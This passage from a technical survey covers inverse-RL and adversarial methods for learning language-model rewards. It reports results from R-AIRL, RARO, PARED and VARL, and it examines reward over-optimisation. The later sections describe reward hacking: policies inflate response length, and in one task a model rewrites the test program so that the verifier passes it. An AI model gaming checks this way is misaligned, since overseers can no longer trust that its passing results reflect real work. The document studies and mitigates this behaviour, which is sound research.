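The critic is a plain classifier despite the name. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, it doesn't include the policy's log-probability or a shaping term, so Fu and colleagues' theorem about recovering the true reward doesn't apply.

Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions. The sparse one scores only the last token, the interval one scores every fifteenth token, and the dense one scores every token. In the first two, unscored tokens are given the next available score. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly on the first attempt. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions. The last column shows results for a policy trained directly on whether its answer was right.

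| Task and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
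| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL in each row beats SFT in seven of nine settings. The sparse version alone also beats SFT in seven, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a version after seeing the scores. But the margins are large only on GSM8K, where SFT on short human-written solutions may have made the models worse. On the other tasks, the gains are about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

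The dense version performed worse than SFT in five settings. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors, which accumulate when every token counts. Averaging the token scores may be another cause. Suppose a 100-token response goes wrong at token 81, and the critic gives the first 80 tokens 1 each and the last 20 tokens −3 each. The average is 0.2, which is higher than that of a correct response scoring 0.1 throughout. The sparse version gives the faulty response −3. Averaging also discards the detail that dense rewards are supposed to provide.

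Checking whether a response reaches the demonstrated answer is close to what a verifier does for these tasks, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers. The last column shows that rewarding correct answers directly worked better in all nine settings. An engineer who only wants a better policy for questions with short answers should probably use that approach. The critic's advantage is that it can score a new response without knowing the answer.

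They used this ability to choose among 16 responses to each question, and accuracy rose in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the dense GSM8K policy that had scored only 38.4. They also used critics built on Llama and Qwen3 to choose among responses from a separate Qwen2.5 model, including on tasks the critics had not trained on, and accuracy improved in all 18 combinations. Critics trained on medical questions raised GSM8K accuracy by 12.1 and 13.0 points, exactly as much as critics trained on GSM8K itself. This exact match is odd, and it also occurs for MMLU-Pro, so these figures may contain a copying error.

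The critic can also locate mistakes. After the researchers altered one step in a correct GSM8K solution, the reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the change up to 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. The critic was trained on the same kinds of change, so other kinds of mistake may be harder to find.

R-AIRL's reward thus works on another model's outputs and, apparently, on other tasks, which is good evidence that the critic learned something more general than the difference between one policy and its demonstrator. But selecting responses is an easier test than training, because training pushes a policy toward responses that the critic overrates. Fanconi and colleagues do not report training a new policy on a finished critic.

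### RARO: one model as policy and critic

R-AIRL needs demonstrations that include the reasoning. Most recorded answers leave it out, since a published poem or a good reply on a web forum shows only the finished product. SFT can train a model to produce such an answer, but not to think before writing it. Maximum likelihood would require summing the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, and there are too many to list.

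*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses IRL to get around this. The policy can reason freely, and a critic compares only its final answer with the demonstrated one. The reason to learn a reward here is that direct fitting is intractable, a case the equivalence between RLHF and direct fitting doesn't cover.

Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), begins with a critic $c$ that labels one answer as "expert" or "policy" and uses the probability of "expert" as the reward. The maximum-likelihood gradient raises this probability for demonstrations and lowers it for the policy's answers. Lowering it is the same as raising the probability of "policy", because the two probabilities add up to 1. Each half of the gradient is therefore a policy gradient for a critic that receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The critic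 can write out its reasoning before it gives a label, and GRPO can train it like the policy.

#### Pairs and ties

That critic receives one answer with nothing to compare it to, so once the policy is good enough that the critic can no longer tell the sources apart, its labels are effectively random. RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to the same question and allows it to output a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
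|---|---|---|
| The demonstration is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

These are the settings for the mathematical tasks. When the critic's confidence is below 55 per cent, it does best by declaring a tie. The policy then gets a constant reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1, which makes its gradient less noisy. During training, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70 per cent.

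A single model serves as both policy and critic, and each batch mixes outputs from the two roles. Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's cases from a replay buffer of all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the policy can cycle through a few tricks, returning to each one when the critic can no longer detect it.

They removed one component at a time while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

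| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely, then it declared only ties |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% | The critic declared only ties |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| No tie option | 38.6% | |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% | |

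SFT scored 35.7 per cent, so removing the buffer or the critic's reasoning eliminated the whole benefit. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the last two differences are inconclusive.

#### Results

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, one solution is 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. The second task was DeepMath, with final answers as the demonstrations. The third was writing a poem from a prompt, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5 judged each new poem against the original.

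| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the original, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, demonstrations preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Rewarding reasoning that makes the demonstrated answer likelier | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

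On Countdown, RARO nearly matches training with a program that checks the answer. The trained model tries combinations, checks whether the result is too high or too low, and tries again, although no demonstration showed this process. It also improved to 61.3 per cent with twice the token limit used in training, while SFT stayed at 40.7 per cent.

The DeepMath result is less independent of a verifier than it appears, because the demonstration given to the critic is the reference answer. Checking whether the policy's answer matches the reference answer is most of what a verifier does. Even so, RARO scores 8.7 points lower than training with the verifier itself.

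Poetry is the most relevant task because nobody can write a checker for it. The rise from 5.9 to 25.0 per cent is large, but GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged the poems, and human readers might rank the poems differently. Training was also less stable on poetry, with the rewards of both roles oscillating.

RARO takes 15 to 32 per cent longer per step than training with a verifier, and it needs more steps because the critic must first learn to judge.

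#### Is the critic a reward?

Cai and colleagues reused the critic to choose among 16 answers from the same model in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 54.4 to 75.0 per cent on Countdown and from about 58 to 68.4 per cent on DeepMath with the 7-billion-parameter model. For poetry with the same model, the win rate stayed at 25.0 per cent. The critic helped select answers on tasks where they are either right or wrong, but it barely helped on tasks like poetry, the kind for which they designed the method.

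They also observe that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that nobody has managed to extract a stable set of criteria from it. In this respect it resembles GAIL's discriminator. They did not try the critic on a new task or use it to train a new policy, so their results support RARO more as a method of imitation than as a way to recover a reward.

### Adding comparisons

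None of these methods uses comparisons, although many developers have both kinds of data. AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback), which Chenliang Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits one reward to both by maximising

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta^*(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

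where $\pi_\theta^*$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$ and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The first term is the IRL objective and the second is RLHF's. Since the first depends on the best policy, AIHF has to alternate between updating the reward and the policy.

Demonstrations and comparisons can fill gaps in each other. Suppose a log holds ten trips, seven on route A, two on B and one on C, while a dispatcher has compared A with B 1,000 times and never seen C. The comparisons determine the reward difference between A and B to within about 0.08, ten times more precisely than the trips do, but only the trips provide any information about C. Li and colleagues report the largest gains over standard methods when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other, as the example suggests. Their main results concern the policy trained alongside the reward, so they do not show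 whether the reward would work for another policy.

### Reading the reward out of an aligned model

The demonstrator in IRL can also be an aligned model. RLHF trains a model to maximise a known kind of reward, so there is a definite reward to recover. An engineer who has the probabilities of both the aligned model and its reference policy can calculate this reward without IRL, using DPO's implicit reward, provided training reached its optimum. IRL is useful when only the model's outputs are available, or when the aim is a separate reward model that people can study.

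Zeng and colleagues' summarisation experiment was partly of this kind. The model that wrote the 10,000 demonstrations had been trained with RLHF on human comparisons of summaries. The learned reward's growing agreement with human judgements therefore shows that some of those preferences can be recovered from the outputs alone. People still had to make the comparisons used to train that model, so the experiment doesn't show that demonstrations can replace comparisons altogether.

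In 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues made it their main goal to recover rewards from language models that RLHF had trained to avoid toxic text. The rewards they extracted with IRL predicted human preferences with up to 80.4 per cent accuracy. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model, as the theory of identifiability predicts. New models that they fine-tuned on the extracted rewards did as well as or better than the originally aligned models on toxicity tests. This comes closest to Fu and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, although avoiding toxic text is a narrow goal that a simple classifier can largely capture.

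## What happens when the policy exploits the learned reward

Training a new policy on a finished reward is a demanding test of that reward because the policy can exploit its mistakes. A learned reward is most accurate for behaviour like its training data, but PPO pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour the data don't cover. Suppose a dispatcher compared only trips at ordinary speeds and usually preferred the faster one. The reward model may then give its highest score to a courier who drives at 150 kilometres an hour. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while real performance falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

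Standard RLHF relies on the KL penalty or fresh human labels to limit exploitation of the learned reward, while adversarial IRL refits the reward against the policy's latest samples.

### The rise and fall under a frozen reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO, with no KL penalty, to train a language model against each smaller reward model.

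The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4. By a divergence of 55 the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, and a larger policy did not make it worse.

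Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to reward errors outside the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the comparisons, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, selecting for a higher score still improves quality, only more slowly.

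Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

### Penalties and fresh labels

Although the KL penalty is standard in RLHF, in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a lower divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

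An engineer then needs to know how far the policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted divergence $K$. In a simple model where response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

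where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. With $\sigma = p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. With a thousand comparisons, letting the divergence exceed 7.6 doesn't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the result still needs to be tested with PPO.

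Collecting fresh labels addresses the cause more directly, because people judge the policy's current behaviour. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward fitting and PPO, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

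### PARED: a reward with eight features

IRL can update the reward without new human labels. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learned from a teacher's responses, with a discriminator supplying the reward. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began exploiting the reward after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was refitted as the student changed.

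Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, make the exploitation easier to examine. Their method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model
- the proportions of five topics in the text
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

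The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 terms, made up of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is $\log D$. An engineer can read the weight of every term, which is impossible with a large neural network. The best such discriminator does no better than chance if and only if each term has the same average in the demonstrations as in the policy's responses. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with squares and products added.

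Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiment. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model serves both. Training uses GRPO with a KL penalty and refits the discriminators before scoring each batch. Half the weight in each refit goes to the initial data and half to recent responses with their matching demonstrations.

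The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, leaving out ties.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations preferred to the policy's responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
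| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED after SFT has the highest win rate, although its 95 per cent confidence interval (83.0 to 88.2) slightly overlaps DPO's (78.9 to 84.7). With only 500 demonstrations, SFT alone reached 57.9 per cent and PARED after SFT reached 65.5 per cent.

The comparison in the third row matters because two of PARED's features are already quality scores from a much larger model. After SFT, learning the feature weights from the demonstrations worked better than maximising those scores. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy, maximising the scores did better, reaching 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 for PARED and 50.1 for SFT alone. The demonstrations therefore don't always add something that the quality scores lack.

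### Freezing PARED's reward

Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies on a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze, with and without length among the features.

| Features and starting point | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| With length, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, after SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

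The worst result comes from freezing the reward after SFT with length included. The policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. This growth follows from the frozen discriminator's weights, which for adults were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. If we ignore length's products with other features, an increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the estimated odds that a response is a demonstration by about ten. By the end, the frozen discriminator usually scored the policy's long responses above the demonstrations.

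With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator ended close to chance.

Length did not increase as much under the frozen reward when training started from the original model. This is probably because the policy already resembled the demonstrations after SFT, so the discriminator in that run had only small differences to learn from. Weights fitted to small differences can be badly wrong once the policy moves further away.

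Leaving length out of the reward features protected the policy about as well as refitting did. When training started from the original model, it gave a higher win rate, though the judge compared the two feature sets in separate batches. So an engineer who can read the weights may be able to fix a shortcut by hand. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

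During PARED training with the refitted reward, which followed SFT, the policy's judged quality improved even though its features moved further from those of the demonstrations. A standard measure of that distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The win rate is therefore evidence that the reward is useful for training, but not that the policy matches the demonstrator.

### VARL: demonstrations against a flawed verifier

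A program that checks answers is also a fixed reward, and a policy can exploit its flaws too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a verifier with a refitted discriminator. Their method is called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), and its reward is

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\; D\big(\phi(y), x\big)$$

where $V$ is 1 if response $y$ passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. The function $\phi$ extracts the part of the response that the discriminator sees. GRPO trains the policy, and the discriminator trains only on policy responses that pass, since the others earn nothing anyway.

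Damani and colleagues tested VARL on a deliberately flawed arithmetic task. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the unchanged test program. The verifier runs whatever test program the model returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied the demonstrations and rewrote the test in a tenth of them.

After SFT on these demonstrations, reinforcement learning with the verifier alone led to exploitation in over 96 per cent of outputs, both without a KL penalty and with penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. Under VARL the rate was 1 per cent, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as with a test the model could not alter.

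Damani and colleagues say the penalty failed because a response with a rewritten test shares most of its tokens with an honest one. The penalty is also small relative to the reward. Suppose the SFT model rewrites the test once in 100 responses. A policy that always does so can have a KL divergence of only $\ln 100 = 4.6$, which gives a penalty of 0.046 at the larger coefficient, while passing the verifier gives a reward of 1. A much larger coefficient would make the penalty for cheating outweigh the reward, but it would also heavily penalize learning correct solutions that the SFT model rarely produces.

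The discriminator's output, by contrast, depends on how often the policy cheats. If 90 per cent of the policy's passing responses rewrite the test and 10 per cent of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.1 for a rewritten test and 0.9 for an honest solution, so the honest solution receives nine times the reward. Under VARL, exploitation started to spread around step 30 but soon fell back to nearly zero.

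Multiplying the two scores matters on this task. If the reward were $V + D$, a response that the discriminator recognised as cheating would still earn 1 from the verifier. With the product, its reward is close to zero.

VARL also helped on tasks where the verifier was incomplete. In bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the unit tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, the verifier was a language model's preference. Training on that preference alone gave more than half of the stories an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. VARL stayed closer to the mix of tones in human stories, and its stories won against human ones 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as those from training on the preference alone.

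### Why the verifier needs outside information

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the record of training against a fixed verifier can't reveal the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one wrong. If the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped, the record would contain the same prompts, responses and rewards. A rule that used only this record to suppress the wrong answers would therefore suppress the correct ones after the swap. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends only on the policy and the verifier's rewards.

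VARL's demonstrations come from outside this record, so they can help separate the two kinds of answer. They don't guarantee it, because an answer can be common among demonstrations and still be wrong. Moya and colleagues instead propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the policy update. In their language-model experiment, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

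### What refitting does not cure

Refitting makes the reward change with every policy update, which can make training unstable. Damani and colleagues say they reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. They stop updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest responses reaches 80 per cent, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a similar rule with PPO, updating the discriminator only when the policy's recent average reward for realism is high enough.

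A refitted discriminator can also forget mistakes the policy no longer makes. RARO's replay buffer addresses this problem. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, likewise fill half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. In their example, a teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse. The ideal reward difference between A and B is $\ln 16 = 2.77$. If the older samples are evenly split between A and B, mixing them in reduces the difference to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to the latest batch.

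In the experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance once during training with the older samples and six times without them. The older samples also raised win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points, but they introduce a bias. If the student in the example matched the teacher exactly, the old samples would still give A a reward 0.77 higher than B. The student would then learn to produce A more often than the teacher does, until newer samples replaced the old ones.

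Superficial features remain a problem even when the reward keeps changing. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, characters and style made training steadier. PARED's eight features also limit the possible shortcuts, but its reward can't favour qualities they miss. RARO and R-AIRL change what their critics compare in order to avoid superficial differences.

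Refitting the reward can't remove a fault that is also in the demonstrations. In the arithmetic task, the ideal discriminator stops discouraging rewritten tests once they fall to 10 per cent of the policy's passing responses, which is their share in the demonstrations. Below that level, it would favour them. VARL's rate of 1 per cent is therefore lower than exact imitation would produce. This may be because its replay buffer kept examples from the early burst of cheating, so the discriminator continued to associate rewritten tests with the policy. If most demonstrations had contained rewritten tests, the discriminator would have encouraged cheating.

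The same mechanism can suppress improvements. Suppose the policy finds a new 3-kilometre road that the courier doesn't know. A refitted discriminator can easily distinguish trips on that road from the courier's, so it gives them a low reward, as it would for speeding. Under a frozen reward of −1.06 per kilometre, the new road would score higher. With fresh human comparisons, a dispatcher can reject speeding and still prefer the shorter route. VARL's verifier can reward a correct answer that the demonstrator would have missed, but among correct answers the discriminator still gives higher rewards to those that look like demonstrations.

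A changing reward is also harder to inspect and reuse. The length weights that exposed PARED's shortcut belonged to the frozen discriminator. After refitting, the weights depend on which policy's responses went into the comparison, a weakness shared by GAIL's discriminator. Training a new policy on the last saved discriminator would again mean optimising a frozen reward, with the same risk of exploitation.

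Selecting among samples puts less optimization pressure on a frozen reward than training a policy against it. Wiliński and colleagues used a fixed PARED reward to choose the best of 16 responses from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the judge preferred the chosen response to a random alternative 58.2 per cent of the time. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8, which limits both the harm from the reward's errors and how much the policy can improve.
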